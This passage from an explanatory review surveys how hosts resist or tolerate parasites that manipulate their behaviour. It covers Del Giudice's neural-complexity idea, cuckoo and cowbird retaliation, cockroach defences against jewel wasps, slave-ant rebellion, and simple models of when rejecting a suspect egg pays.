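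Manipulation might also be rare in large animals for ordinary reasons. Few predators eat them, and they live long enough for many parasites to reach the next host unaided, so parasites gain less from manipulating them. They are also expensive to keep and infect, so researchers have run far fewer experiments on them. In Hafer-Hahmann's meta-analysis, host size and some other proxies for predation did not clearly predict the strength of manipulation. But most of her hosts were arthropods, and all the parasites were worms, so the analysis left out *Toxoplasma* and rabies. She also measured how strongly behaviour changed, while Del Giudice's claim is about how complex the change is.

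### How to test the idea

Almost every trait on Del Giudice's list has another explanation. Redundancy protects a brain from strokes and seizures as well as from parasites. Pulses are less sensitive to noise than steady levels, can carry more information and may use less energy. Releasing two neurotransmitters together allows finer control of timing. A trait that evolved for another reason might also protect the host from manipulation, so showing that it does so isn't enough to show that it evolved as a defence. A useful test needs a prediction that the other explanations don't make.

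Del Giudice suggests comparing related hosts or populations with different parasites, and watching what happens when a parasite arrives or disappears. In practice, such tests might look like this:

| Comparison | If parasites shaped the trait | If it evolved for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same dose of serotonin to gammarids from populations with and without the worm | Gammarids that live with the worm respond less | Both respond alike |
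| Compare related species whose parasites act on different neurotransmitters | Each species is less sensitive to the one its own parasite uses | Differences follow body size or habitat |
| Follow a population that has lost its manipulator | Individual differences in signalling shrink | They stay the same |

The last comparison has a precedent in birds. When they escape cuckoos and other birds that lay eggs in their nests, their own egg markings quickly become less varied.

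Researchers do not appear to have run any of these tests on nervous systems since 2019. Hafer-Hahmann's copepod experiment, published that year, comes closest to another of Del Giudice's suggestions, breeding hosts for resistance, but it did not examine the copepods' nerves.

Researchers have made more progress with computer models of immune systems. In *Pleiotropy promotes the evolution of inducible immune responses*, simulated hosts with networks of signalling proteins evolved for 500 generations alongside parasites that disrupted the signals. The networks could gain, lose and rewire proteins, but larger networks carried a larger fitness penalty. A similar model of nerve signals could show whether manipulation alone would produce redundancy, and how common infection would have to be for that to happen.

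In *Laser-based selective killing of a manipulative parasite reveals partial reversibility*, Perrot-Minnot, Cézilly and Musset used a laser to kill thorny-headed worms inside living gammarids, and the changes in the gammarids partly reversed. The same method could test whether a host's nervous system had been compensating for the parasite. If it had, the correction would outlast the worm, and the host's behaviour should briefly overshoot normal in the opposite direction. Ordinary feedback would have the same effect, so an overshoot would demonstrate compensation but not what it evolved for.

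Specialised defences make sense only if specialised attacks are common. *Zombies without puppeteers*, a 2026 paper, suggests that a parasite that makes wasps desert their nests may do so just by making them ill. If the same is true of many supposed manipulators, nervous systems may have faced less manipulation than Del Giudice assumes.

The idea is best known for its possible consequences for medicine. Antidepressants suddenly stop working in about 10–20% of patients, and Del Giudice suggests that the brain may be responding to the drug as it would to a parasite. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe Your Zoloft Stopped Working* (2019) brought this suggestion to a wide audience, but ordinary feedback could also make a drug stop working. Del Giudice also suggests, more usefully, that drugs might keep working longer if doctors gave them in timed pulses or combined several with different targets. Even if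 that worked, it would show only that the brain compensates for steady, single changes, which an animal that had never encountered a manipulator would also need to do.

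## What can a host gain once it cannot stop the manipulation?

An animal too small to maintain a well-defended brain may still be able to reduce its losses to a manipulator. A gammarid that a bird is going to eat loses only the offspring it has not yet had, so it benefits from having more of them before it is eaten.

Daoust, King and colleagues (2015), in *Making the best of a bad situation*, suggest two ways hosts might evolve to limit the harm from manipulation they cannot stop. One is partial resistance, where the host resists some of the manipulation and so delays its death long enough to reproduce again. The other is a bypass, a new trait that reduces the harm without changing the manipulation itself. The researchers present both as possibilities that biologists have seldom explored, not as documented defences, and say there is little evidence that hosts resist behavioural manipulation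 at all.

### Buying time or using it better

An invented example shows how much each option could be worth. Suppose that on each day a manipulated gammarid has a 10% chance of a bird eating it and a 2% chance of dying in some way that is useless to the worm inside it. The gammarid takes ten days to produce a brood. If s is its chance of surviving long enough to produce one brood, the number of further broods it can expect is

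s + s² + s³ + … = s / (1 − s)

Here s is 0.88¹⁰, or about 0.28, so the gammarid can expect about 0.39 more broods. An uninfected gammarid, which faces only the 2% risk, can expect about 4.5.

| Manipulated gammarid | Daily risk from birds | Further broods expected | Worm's chance of reaching a bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has neither defence | 10% | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Partly resists, halving the risk from birds | 5% | 0.94 | 0.71 |
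| Bypasses, with a brood every five days that is 60% of normal size | 10% | 0.67 (in full-sized broods) | 0.83 |

Partial resistance more than doubles the host's remaining offspring, but it lowers the worm's chance of transmission by only a seventh, because birds still eat most of the gammarids. Worms that overcame the resistance would have an advantage, though a much smaller one than if the host had blocked the manipulation completely. The bypass doesn't harm the worm, provided the extra broods don't use energy the worm would otherwise have taken.

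Partial resistance is easiest to imagine when a manipulation consists of several separate changes. For example, if a gammarid carrying the fluke *Microphallus papillorobustus* resisted only the attraction to light, it would presumably spend less time near the surface. Daoust and colleagues therefore expect these defences to matter most for how manipulations with several parts evolve.

### Hosts that salvage something

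Hosts adjust their reproduction when infection threatens it. Minchella and LoVerde reported in 1981 that infected snails lay eggs faster. Many flukes eventually castrate the snails they develop in, so a snail that lays faster has offspring it would otherwise never have. *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* (Lefèvre, Adamo and colleagues, 2009) lists this among many such responses, including more courtship, larger broods and greater care of the young. It also cites cases in which a high risk of infection led a whole population to mature earlier, so that even animals that never met the parasite bred early.

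The caterpillar *Platyprepia virginalis* does better still. It normally prefers lupine but switches to hemlock when it carries the larva of a parasitic fly. Infected caterpillars that eat hemlock can survive the fly's emergence and become adults as fertile as uninfected ones. The flies benefit too, because their pupae are heavier when the caterpillar has eaten hemlock.

These responses compensate for the damage an infection does. They make a bypass plausible, because a snail that can lay eggs early when a fluke is about to castrate it could presumably do the same if the fluke were about to get it eaten. But none of them is an example of a host bypassing a change in its behaviour.

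About a quarter of the ladybirds that guarded a wasp's cocoon in the bodyguard experiment recovered, although they had lost many of their internal organs to the larva and, as National Geographic reports, had then stood guard for a week without food. *Host behaviour manipulation as an evolutionary route towards attenuation of parasitoid virulence* (Maure, Doyon and colleagues, 2014), from the same research group, showed that ladybirds can also keep their ability to reproduce. *The genome sequence of a braconid wasp, Dinocampus coccinellae (Schrank, 1802)* adds that very large ladybirds have occasionally lived to reproduce again and then served as hosts a second time.

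A host that survives may still fail to reproduce. The bacterium *Regiella insecticola* helps some aphids survive attack by parasitoid wasps, but *Endosymbiotic Regiella insecticola reduce mummification in native and transinfected aphid hosts* reports that the bacterium does not prevent damage to the aphids' reproduction. Among the ladybirds, at most the quarter that survive can breed again.

It is also unclear whether the ladybird evolved to recover or the wasp evolved to leave it alive. Maure and colleagues suggest that the wasp's need for a living guard led it to evolve to do less harm. The ladybird could still have evolved to improve its own chances, because a gene that raised survival after guarding from 25% to 30% would increase an infected ladybird's expected later offspring by a fifth.

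Whether the wasp would evolve a response depends on when the ladybird's gene acts. *Who is the puppet master?* (Dheilly, Maure and colleagues, 2015) found that replication of a virus the wasp carries correlates with the ladybird's changed behaviour. A ladybird that suppressed the virus while the wasp was still in its cocoon might walk away and leave it unprotected. That would be resistance to manipulation, and it would favour wasps whose virus was harder to suppress. A ladybird that recovered faster after the wasp had flown would not harm the wasp, so its recovery would not favour wasps that could prevent it.

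### When the host's remedy suits the parasite

Compensation can help the parasite as well as the host. A mosquito infected with *Plasmodium gallinaceum*, a malaria parasite of birds, lays fewer eggs. If it can bite more often, its egg production recovers completely, but the extra bites also give the parasite more chances to spread. Host and parasite can also both benefit when a fluke infects a Hawaiian coral. The fluke makes infected polyps swell and turn pink, and butterflyfish, its next host, prefer to eat them. The coral loses a polyp that was slowing its growth and grows a healthy one in its place.

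Lefèvre and colleagues suggest that some parasites may have evolved to do the specific damage that provokes a host response useful to the parasite. Such a parasite would need no special effort to control behaviour, since "the host is doing the job". Jensen and colleagues' idea that a parasite could drain its host harder once it is ready to move on is a version of this hypothesis. When Lefèvre and colleagues wrote, nobody had designed a study to test it, and their examples had all received other explanations.

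*When should a trophically transmitted parasite exploit host compensatory responses?* (Dubois, Thomas and Brodeur, 2013) simulated a parasite that needs a predator to eat its host. The parasite could provoke compensation by the host, manipulate the host directly or do both. Hosts could compensate or not, and some could suppress half the effect of direct manipulation. The simulation ran for many generations, until the mix of strategies settled.

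The conflict of interest shows up in two conditions. In one set of their values, infection cuts a host's fertility to 40% of normal and compensation restores it to 60%. Half of the hosts are eaten anyway, and compensating raises that share by x. The host then does better by compensating if

0.6 × (0.5 − x) > 0.4 × 0.5

which means that x must be below about 0.17. On the parasite's side, reaching the right predator is worth 20 offspring, half of the predators are the right kind, and provoking the response reduces its fitness by 0.2. It gains if

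20 × 0.5 × x > 0.2

so x must be above 0.02. Between 2 and 17 extra deaths per hundred hosts, both sides gain from the response. Above 17, the host does better to stop compensating, and the parasite gets nothing for the damage it has done. So when compensation makes death more likely, the parasite can exploit only a moderate response. If it changes merely which predator eats the host, and not how often, the host always gains by compensating.

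Dubois and colleagues conclude that the strategy should be more common in parasites that do not need their host to die, such as those that spread by contact or biting insects. They expected most parasites that need a predator to eat their host to combine provoked compensation with direct manipulation, and transmission was highest when the two affected different traits. They also suggest that the small behavioural changes many parasites cause may be a compromise between parasite and host. That is reasonable, but the changes could also be small because manipulation has drawbacks for the parasite.

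A host that can compensate has less to gain from resisting, so resistance should evolve less readily. Compensation can't explain every manipulation, though. Lefèvre and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine what an ant infected with a lancet fluke could be compensating for when it climbs a blade of grass.

### Punishing hosts that resist

A host may also do better by complying if the parasite punishes resistance. Amotz Zahavi suggested in 1979 that cuckoos do this. Cuckoos are brood parasites, which leave their young for another species to raise, and a host can defend itself by throwing out the foreign egg. If the cuckoo then destroys the nest, the host may lose more by rejecting the egg than by accepting it. In theory, other parasites could also select for cooperative hosts by doing extra harm to those that don't comply, a strategy called *facultative virulence*.

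Magpies provide some evidence that a host can gain by accepting a parasite's eggs. They can raise at least some of their own young alongside those of the great spotted cuckoo, and magpies that threw out cuckoo eggs lost more nests than those that kept them. Where cuckoos were common, magpies that had rejected a cuckoo egg from their first clutch were also more likely to find one in their second.

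The best-known experiment is by Hoover and Robinson (2007), on the brown-headed cowbird and one of its hosts, the prothonotary warbler. The warblers accept cowbird eggs, so the researchers removed the eggs from some nests and left them in others. They also protected the nests from other predators and controlled whether cowbirds could get in. Where cowbirds had access, 56% of the nests without the egg were destroyed, compared with 6% of those that still had it. No nests were destroyed where cowbirds could not get in.

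At these rates, 44% of nests survive when warblers reject the cowbird egg and 94% survive when they accept it. Ignoring second nesting attempts, rejection therefore benefits a warbler only if a surviving nest without a cowbird chick produces more than twice as many warbler young as one with a cowbird chick. The warblers in the experiment produced more offspring when the cowbird egg stayed.

Researchers dispute why the cowbirds destroy nests. Cowbirds also destroyed 20% of the nests that had never contained a cowbird egg, where there was nothing to retaliate against. Most of the warblers that lost a nest built another, and cowbirds laid in 85% of these. So the cowbirds may be "farming" the warblers, destroying nests so that the hosts start again and give them another chance to lay. Arcese and colleagues had already proposed a similar explanation for song sparrows in 1996.

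Farming alone would predict similar losses in all nests without a cowbird egg, but 56% of nests whose cowbird egg had been removed were lost, compared with 20% of nests that never had one. However, a cowbird that has laid in a nest knows where it is and may be more likely to return. The experiment therefore cannot show whether cowbirds are punishing hosts or farming the nests they remember.

The distinction between farming and punishment hardly matters for the warbler, because rejecting the egg endangers its nest either way. It matters more for explaining how the cowbird's behaviour could have evolved. A cowbird that farms hosts benefits within weeks, whereas punishment that only makes hosts more compliant over many generations would benefit every cowbird in the area, including those that never destroyed a nest.

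Retaliation is hardest to explain in hosts of the common cuckoo, because the cuckoo chick throws out all of the host's own eggs. Accepting the cuckoo's egg therefore saves none of that clutch. Pagel and colleagues (1998) found in a model that retaliation could still evolve in these hosts if those that accept the egg are parasitised less often in later clutches of the same season. For this to work, cuckoos would need a good memory for the location and state of each nest.

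A parasite inside its host would instead have to detect resistance and respond to it. Some parasites can adjust to their surroundings. The fluke *Coitocaecum parvum*, for example, matures early inside its crustacean host if it detects no chemical signs of the fish it would normally move on to. This is still far from punishing a host. Lefèvre and colleagues consider such punishment possible but acknowledge that examples are scarce.

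### Why tolerance keeps parasites common

As a gene for resistance to infection spreads over many generations, parasites become rarer. The gene then gives less benefit, and if resistance uses up energy, the gene may stop spreading before every host has it. A gene for tolerating the parasite doesn't make parasites rarer, so its advantage doesn't shrink as it spreads. Tolerance also doesn't favour parasites that can overcome it, so it can last, but the host population goes on living with the parasite.

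Tolerance may even make the parasite more common. In the model from Singh and Best (2024), *The impact of sterility-mortality tolerance and recovery-transmission trade-offs on host–parasite coevolution*, an infection ends when the host recovers or dies, and tolerance can reduce the deaths that infection causes. With typical values, infections end at a rate of 3.05 per unit of time without this tolerance and 2.05 with it. The average infection then lasts about 50% longer, and the host can infect others throughout.

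The parasite still evolves in this model. A tolerant host gives it longer to spread, which changes the rate of spread that selection favours. If the hosts split into two types with different forms of tolerance, the parasite can split as well. Tolerance therefore creates little selection for parasites that can defeat it, but it can still change which kind of parasite does best.

Tolerance may also make hosts less likely to avoid infection. *Taking cues from ecological and evolutionary theories to expand the landscape* (Love, Heckley and Webber, 2024) describes a hypothetical population that first evolves to avoid water contaminated with a parasite. It then evolves tolerance, which reduces the harm from infection so that avoiding the water is no longer worthwhile. More animals would then become infected, although each would suffer less.

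Whether hosts should tolerate or resist a parasite can depend on who their neighbours are, because an infected animal that reduces its own infectiousness mainly helps others. Walsman, Lambe and Stephenson (2024), in *Associating with kin selects for disease resistance and against tolerance*, modelled this with values from guppies and the worms that live on them. They assumed that an infected fish does better for itself by tolerating the worm than by resisting it, and they varied the share of encounters that were random rather than only with kin.

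When all encounters were random, infected fish evolved maximum tolerance, and uninfected fish had to invest heavily in avoiding infection. When some encounters were with kin, a second outcome was also stable, in which infected fish resisted strongly and uninfected fish needed little defence. In that case, the parasite died out and the population became denser. A population's starting point determined which outcome it reached.

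The second outcome was stable even at R = 0.99, though only populations that started near it would reach it. It was stable because resisting is very hard on an infected fish, and each relative it protects avoids that burden as well as the infection. In a deliberately unrealistic version of the model, this effect was strong enough that infected fish evolved to avoid passing on an infection that made its carriers live longer.

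The form of resistance also matters. A guppy that fights the worm with its immune system bears the whole burden itself, but one that keeps away from others also deprives its relatives of company that protects them from predators. Living among kin therefore favours immune resistance more strongly than behavioural resistance. Walsman and colleagues varied R from 0 to 1 and the other values by up to 50% in either direction. The tolerant outcome was stable in 71% of the workable cases with behavioural resistance, but in only 12% with immune resistance. The resistant outcome was stable in 87% and 92%, respectively.

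The worms in this model spread directly between fish and do not evolve. A thorny-headed worm has to pass through a fish or a bird before it can infect another gammarid, and its eggs may land far from the first host's relatives. Kinship should therefore favour resistance to this kind of manipulation less strongly. Its effect may be stronger in an ant colony, where an infected worker's relatives are all close by, if the parasite can spread within the colony.

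### Coming to need the parasite

A host that lives with a common parasite for long enough may evolve to function best when infected. This evolved dependence can happen even if the parasite has never benefited the host.

Suppose that a parasite raises some signal in its host by one unit, and that the harm to the host is the square of the signal's distance from its ideal level. A share q of the population carries the parasite, and a host's genes cannot set one baseline for infected animals and another for uninfected ones. If the host evolves a baseline that is x below the ideal, the average harm is

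q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x²

This is smallest when x = q. With 90% of hosts infected, the baseline should fall by 0.9. An infected host is then only 0.1 above its ideal level and suffers a harm of 0.01, whereas an uninfected one is 0.9 below it and suffers 0.81. The shift reduces the average harm from 0.9 to 0.09, but an experimenter who cured an infected animal would make it much worse off. In this model, a cure leaves the animal worse off whenever more than half of the population is infected.

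Such dependence seems to exist in *Asobara tabida*, a wasp that attacks fruit fly larvae and carries *Wolbachia*, the bacterium that killed male butterflies in Samoa. When Dedeine and colleagues (2001) removed the bacteria with antibiotics, the female wasps could no longer produce mature eggs. One plausible explanation is that the bacterium interferes with normal cell death in the ovary, and the wasp's own control of that process evolved to offset the interference. Johnson and Foster's suggestion that mammals' brains may have adapted to their gut microbes follows the same logic.

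A sharp decline after losing a parasite therefore doesn't show that the parasite was ever beneficial. The parasite may have supplied something useful, or the host may have evolved to correct for a harm and still be making the correction. To tell these apart, researchers can compare the host with a close relative that has never lived with the parasite. If the relative does as well uninfected as the adapted host does infected, the host could probably have done without anything the parasite supplies.

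## How do hosts detect and repel a manipulator in time?

A host that compensates for a manipulator or comes to depend on one has already failed to keep it out. Hosts do better if they notice an attack early enough to stop it before it takes effect. The best measurement of how much this matters comes from cockroaches attacked by the jewel wasp, which stings them in the brain.

Biologists had studied the wasp's venom closely, but not how a cockroach might avoid the sting in any detail. Catania (2018), in *How Not to Be Turned into a Zombie*, filmed 55 staged encounters between wasps and American cockroaches in slow motion. The most successful cockroaches raised their bodies on stiff legs, which put their necks out of the wasp's reach, and kicked at its head with their spiny hind legs. If the kicks failed, the raised posture still helped them detect and dodge the wasp's lunge. Once grasped,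 a cockroach could push the stinger away with its legs or stab at the wasp with its spines. As a last resort, some bit the wasp's abdomen while it was stinging them in the head.

Cockroaches fared best against wasps when they defended themselves early. *Meet the karate cockroach and other hard-kicking animals* (Langley, 2018) reports that 63% of adult cockroaches that defended themselves escaped, compared with 14% of those that did not. Escaping meant that the wasp had not stung the cockroach after three minutes in the chamber. Live Science's *Roaches Kick Wasps in the Head to Avoid Becoming Zombies* adds that the wasps ambushed about half of the cockroaches, which put up no defence.

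These figures allow a rough estimate of how much vigilance helps. If half the adults in a group noticed the wasp in time to fight, about 38% of the group would escape. If 80% noticed, about 53% would. This assumes that the cockroaches the wasps ambushed would have fought as well as the others, which may be wrong. The cockroaches were not randomly assigned to fight, so the fighters may have been healthier or met clumsier wasps.

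The wasps nearly always stung juveniles, whether or not they kicked. Catania says in *Karate kicks keep cockroaches from becoming zombies, wasp chow* (2018) that a wasp usually works out that it can find a smaller, less defensive cockroach elsewhere. Outdoors, a vigilant adult therefore benefits partly at the expense of another cockroach. If every cockroach nearby could kick as hard, wasps would presumably try for longer before giving up.

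### Why defence fails after the sting

The wasp stings twice. The first sting, in the thorax, lasts about 16 seconds and briefly paralyses the front legs, which the cockroach would otherwise use to hold off the stinger. The cockroach then has little chance of preventing the second sting, in the head, which lasts about 39 seconds.

Gal and Libersat (2010), in *A Wasp Manipulates Neuronal Activity in the Sub-Esophageal Ganglion*, worked out why the second sting is so effective by studying the sub-esophageal ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells in the cockroach's head. When they removed the ganglion before the attack, wasps kept their stingers in the head for an average of 196 seconds, apparently searching for it.

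They then injected a local anaesthetic into the ganglion of cockroaches that no wasp had stung. Time spent walking in a ten-minute trial fell from 4.4 minutes to 0.4, and the distance the cockroaches ran when startled fell from 30 centimetres to 2. An hour later the cockroaches behaved normally again. Wasp venom in the same place had a similar effect, but neither substance reduced walking when injected into the neighbouring ganglion.

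A stung cockroach can still swim, fly and turn itself over. Its senses and muscles work, but it rarely starts to walk. In *Suppression of host nocifensive behavior by parasitoid wasp venom*, unstung cockroaches ran for about 9 seconds after a touch on the abdomen, while stung ones responded for about 0.3 seconds. After the sting, a cockroach can detect a threat and still not run from it, so vigilance is of little use.

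The venom can take up to two hours to make a cockroach sluggish, according to *Parasitoid wasp venom re-programs host behavior*, so a stung cockroach might have time to leave. But it spends the first half hour grooming itself, and none of these studies describes one that escaped. Waiting for the venom to wear off doesn't help much either, because the sluggishness lasts three to seven days, while the wasp's larva hatches after two days and feeds on the cockroach for about three more.

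### Why experience rarely helps

A cockroach that loses to a jewel wasp dies, so it cannot learn from the encounter. The review *Integrating Concepts of Physiological and Behavioral Resistance to Parasites* explains that even hosts that survive an infection may learn little from it. Animals usually learn to connect two events only if they happen within seconds of each other, and most infections take days to cause symptoms. By then the host has done many other things that it could wrongly blame. As late as the nineteenth century, many people believed that they caught diseases by breathing bad air.

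There are exceptions where the harm comes quickly. Mice attacked by biting flies burrow into their bedding the next time they meet flies, even if an experimenter has removed the flies' biting mouthparts. Mice can also learn to do this by watching other mice. Animals can connect a taste with a stomach upset several hours later, which is long enough to cover some fast-acting infections.

Otherwise, animals probably have to rely on inherited reactions to general warning signs, such as faeces or sick companions. These signs are imprecise because a host can rarely perceive the parasite itself. Gypsy moth caterpillars, for example, avoid leaves on which a virus has killed other caterpillars. De Roode and Lefèvre (2012), in *Behavioral Immunity in Insects*, report that they also avoid the bodies of uninfected caterpillars and pieces of leaf smeared with molasses. These are false alarms, defences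 triggered when there is no threat, and they make the caterpillar miss a safe meal.

### Defence by the group

Animals that live together can also protect each other. Biologists call this social immunity, and most of the evidence comes from ants, bees and termites.

Hosts can avoid a parasite as a group. Some flies lay their eggs in foraging ants, and the larvae eventually decapitate the ants. The flies are active by day, and when they are around, leaf-cutter ants switch to foraging at night.

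If a parasite reaches a member of the group, others can remove it before it enters the body. *Coptotermes formosanus* termites groom nestmates that carry the spores of a dangerous fungus more than clean ones, and can remove over 80% of the spores. They swallow the spores, and the fungus doesn't seem to grow in their guts. They probably recognise contaminated nestmates by the smell of the spores. Contact with nestmates that have already been exposed to the fungus can also make termites more resistant to it.

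The group can also sacrifice the infected animal. Honeybees remove diseased larvae from the nest, which protects the colony against a fungus, a bacterium and a parasitic mite. Termites often attack and eat nestmates that carry fungal spores. The infected ants that walk away and die alone may also protect their colony, without the others having to detect the infection.

Few of these parasites are known to manipulate behaviour, and the studies tested protection against disease. But the same defences should also work against a manipulator that has to enter through the skin. Nestmates can also respond to a manipulated ant's smell or odd behaviour, because the parasite has not affected their own nervous systems.

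Group defence, like resistance in the guppy model, should evolve more readily among relatives. Avoidance is much less likely to evolve in models where social contact is valuable but also spreads the parasite.

### Captives that kill their captors' young

Some ants captured by a parasite can still defend their relatives. Workers of the slave-making ant *Protomognathus americanus* raid the nests of *Temnothorax* ants, kill or drive out the adults and carry off the young. The stolen ants mature in the raiders' nest, where they find food, clean, and raise the raiders' offspring, work the raiders can no longer do themselves.

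*Temnothorax* colonies have several defences against a raid, including fighting and quick evacuation. The raiders counter the evacuation with a chemical that makes the colony panic, according to *Species-specific genes under selection characterize the co-evolution of slavemaker and host lifestyles*. Biologists long thought that ants could not evolve defences for use after capture, because captive workers do not reproduce.

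Achenbach and Foitzik (2009), in *First Evidence for Slave Rebellion*, collected 88 raider colonies and showed that captives do defend themselves, or at least their relatives. Yong (2009), in *The rebellion of the ant slaves*, reports that the captives raised nearly all the raiders' larvae until they became pupae, the stage before adulthood. About two thirds of the pupae then died, including 83% of the future queens but only 3% of the males. In about 30% of cases the captives pulled a healthy pupa apart. Another 53% of the deaths came from neglect, after workers had moved the pupae out of the nest chamber. In free *Temnothorax* colonies, only 3–10% of pupae died.

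Pamminger, Leingärtner and colleagues (2012), in *Geographic distribution of the anti-parasite trait "slave rebellion" and potential costs*, argue that the captives are not simply bad at raising another species. Larvae need more care than pupae because workers have to feed them, yet over 95% of the raiders' larvae survive. If poor care were killing the pupae, it should have killed the larvae first.

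The captives can benefit only through relatives. A raider nest contains about five raider workers on average, so losing most of its pupae should greatly reduce the number of later raids. A *Temnothorax* colony often occupies several nests, and the neighbouring nests spared may belong to the captives' sisters. The behaviour could therefore spread if captives usually live near their relatives.

Which pupae the captives kill seems to depend on which ones they can recognise. Queen pupae survived worst in both studies, although killing future workers should help the captives' relatives most, because workers carry out the raids. Pamminger and colleagues suggest that queen pupae, which are larger, carry more of the chemicals that identify them as foreign. Captives also kill fewer of the pupae whose scent is closer to that of local hosts, which gives raiders that match the local scent an advantage.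 Male pupae's high survival in the first study did not recur in the second, so it may have been peculiar to the first sample.

Captive ants may not recognise some young as foreign until they emerge as adults. *Enslaved ants*, a review of this research, describes a case in which *Temnothorax* workers cared for the pupae of a raider queen that had taken over their colony, then killed all the workers that emerged.

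A captive that kills a raider pupa seems to risk little, because nobody has seen raiders punish captives for it, as cowbirds may punish warblers. But if ants evolve to reject any pupa that smells slightly wrong, free colonies may also kill some of their own. In West Virginia, 33% of raider pupae survived, along with 75% of the hosts' own pupae in free nests. In Ohio the figures were 54% and 93%. This fits the idea that stricter recognition kills more pupae of both kinds, but Pamminger and colleagues had only three sites and could not test it formally. The figures are also a little uncertain, because Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *Slave rebellion is widespread in ants* (2012), the study's announcement, gives 27% for raider pupae in West Virginia and 58% in Ohio.

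### Manipulation by signals

The raiders' pupae need no venom to make the captives care for them, because the captives already care for pupae. Cuckoos also rely on existing behaviour, since small birds sit on the eggs in their nests. Natural selection cannot remove this response without also removing the birds' care for their own eggs, so it can only make them choosier about which eggs they accept.

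Many cuckoo hosts have evolved to throw out or abandon eggs of the wrong size or colour. This favours cuckoos whose eggs look more like the host's, and better mimicry in turn favours hosts that notice smaller differences.

A host species can also change its own eggs. If each female's egg markings are alike within her clutch but differ from her neighbours', a cuckoo cannot match every nest. Suppose a host population has four equally common patterns and a cuckoo always lays eggs with one of them. If it chooses nests at random, its eggs will match only a quarter of them, even if it copies that pattern perfectly. Hosts that have escaped cuckoos lose some of the variety in their egg markings, perhaps because it no longer protects them.

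When cuckoo eggs are very good copies of the host's own, hosts may do better to look for a later sign. The superb fairy-wren of Australia accepts a bronze-cuckoo's egg but can recognise and reject the chick, though by then the parents have spent time incubating the egg.

### Retrieve, ignore or reject

Many ground-nesting birds roll an egg back if it slips out of the nest, and greylag geese will do this with almost any egg-shaped object. A host that sees a foreign egg just outside its nest therefore has reason both to bring it in and to get rid of it.

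Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Dynamics of evolutionary succession and coordination between opposite adaptations in cuckoo hosts*, tested what birds do in this situation, using two related species that nest in the same reserve in southern China. Common cuckoos lay in the nests of the local Oriental magpie-robins but are not known to use those of the white-rumped shamas.

In the first experiment, Yang and Zhang replaced one egg in each nest with a blue clay model. Unlike the hosts' own eggs, the model resembled the blue eggs that cuckoos often lay in China. They checked the nests daily for six days. Magpie-robins rejected the model in 19 of 39 nests (49%) and shamas in 8 of 35 (23%), by throwing it out or deserting the nest. No birds deserted the control nests, which Yang and Zhang checked in the same way without swapping an egg.

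They then put an egg 2 centimetres outside the rim of the nest cup. In some nests this was a blue model. In others it was one of the bird's own eggs, which served as a perfect mimic. The number of nests with each response was:

| Bird | Egg outside the cup | Rejected | Ignored | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-robin | Blue model | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Shama | Blue model | 3 | 17 | 3 |
| Magpie-robin | Its own | 1 | 10 | 13 |
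| Shama | Its own | 1 | 9 | 15 |

Magpie-robins rejected about half the blue model eggs, whether the eggs lay inside or outside the nest, so their defence against cuckoos seems to override the older habit of retrieving eggs. The birds rejected their own eggs only twice, both times by deserting the nest rather than throwing the egg out. But in about 40% of nests they left their own egg outside the cup, where they couldn't incubate it.

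Yang and Zhang regard ignoring an egg as a compromise between retrieving and rejecting it. Shamas, which are less able to recognise foreign eggs, ignored eggs most often when faced with a blue model, and less often when the egg was their own. This pattern would make sense if the birds do nothing when they are unsure, but an egg outside the nest may also fail to trigger a response.

The comparison between the species is weaker evidence about cuckoos. Yang and Zhang found no cuckoo eggs in the nest boxes, perhaps because the entrances were too small for cuckoos, so they didn't know how often cuckoos laid in magpie-robin nests. They used the birds' ability to recognise eggs as a measure of pressure from cuckoos, which makes it hard to show independently that cuckoos caused the difference. The species may also respond differently to odd eggs for other reasons.

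### When rejecting an odd egg pays

A host that looks for foreign eggs will sometimes suspect one of its own, because its eggs vary in appearance. Whether it should throw out an odd-looking egg depends on how likely the egg is to be foreign, and on how much the host would lose by throwing out its own egg or by keeping a foreign one.

Suppose that cuckoos lay in one nest in ten. An egg looks odd to the parents in 80% of the nests with a cuckoo egg and in 10% of the nests without one. Of 100 nests, 10 contain a cuckoo egg, and an egg looks odd in 8 of these. One of the host's own eggs looks odd in 9 of the other 90 nests. So 17 nests have an egg that looks odd, and it is a cuckoo egg in 8 of them, or 47%.

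An odd egg is therefore slightly more likely to be the bird's own. Suppose throwing out a cuckoo egg saves three of the host's chicks, while throwing out one of the host's own eggs loses one chick. Across the 100 nests, rejecting every odd egg saves 24 chicks and loses 9, so hosts do better by rejecting odd eggs even though more than half of them are their own.

Now suppose the cuckoos evolve better mimicry, so their eggs look odd in only 20% of the nests where they lay. Then 2 nests have an odd foreign egg and 9 still have an odd egg of the host's own, so the chance that an odd egg is foreign falls to 18%. Rejecting odd eggs would save 6 chicks and lose 9, so the birds do better to accept every egg, even though cuckoos are as common as before.

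In general, if a share q of nests contain a foreign egg, d is the chance that a nest with one has an odd-looking egg, and f is the chance that a clean nest has one, rejection pays when

d / f > ((1 − q) / q) × (L / B)

Here B is the number of chicks that a correct rejection saves, and L is the number that a false alarm loses. With these values, d must be more than three times f. It falls from eight times f to only twice f when the cuckoos' mimicry improves.

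| Nests with a cuckoo egg | Nests with a cuckoo egg in which an egg looks odd | Chance that an odd egg is foreign | Chicks gained or lost per rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 47% | +0.88 |
| 10% | 20% | 18% | −0.27 |
| 3% | 80% | 20% | −0.21 |
| 30% | 20% | 46% | +0.85 |

Rejecting eggs can be a mistake if cuckoos are rare enough, even when their eggs are poor copies. The host should stop rejecting when the share of nests containing a cuckoo egg falls below about 4% for the original eggs, or about 14% for the better copies.

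This also explains why it is useful for hosts to watch for cuckoos before an egg appears. If a bird has seen a cuckoo near its nest, and 30% of nests in this situation contain a cuckoo egg, it should reject an odd egg that it would otherwise do better to keep, as the last row shows. Many hosts attack cuckoos on sight, which may drive some away before they can lay.

Hosts can also improve the ratio of d to f by changing their eggs. If the eggs within a clutch became more alike, so that only 5% of clean nests contained an odd one, rejecting the better copies would again save more chicks than it lost, 6 for every 4.5. Having four egg patterns in the host population would help more. A cuckoo's egg would have the wrong pattern in three quarters of the nests, and if a wrong pattern always looked odd, hosts would again notice the cuckoo's egg in 80% of cases.

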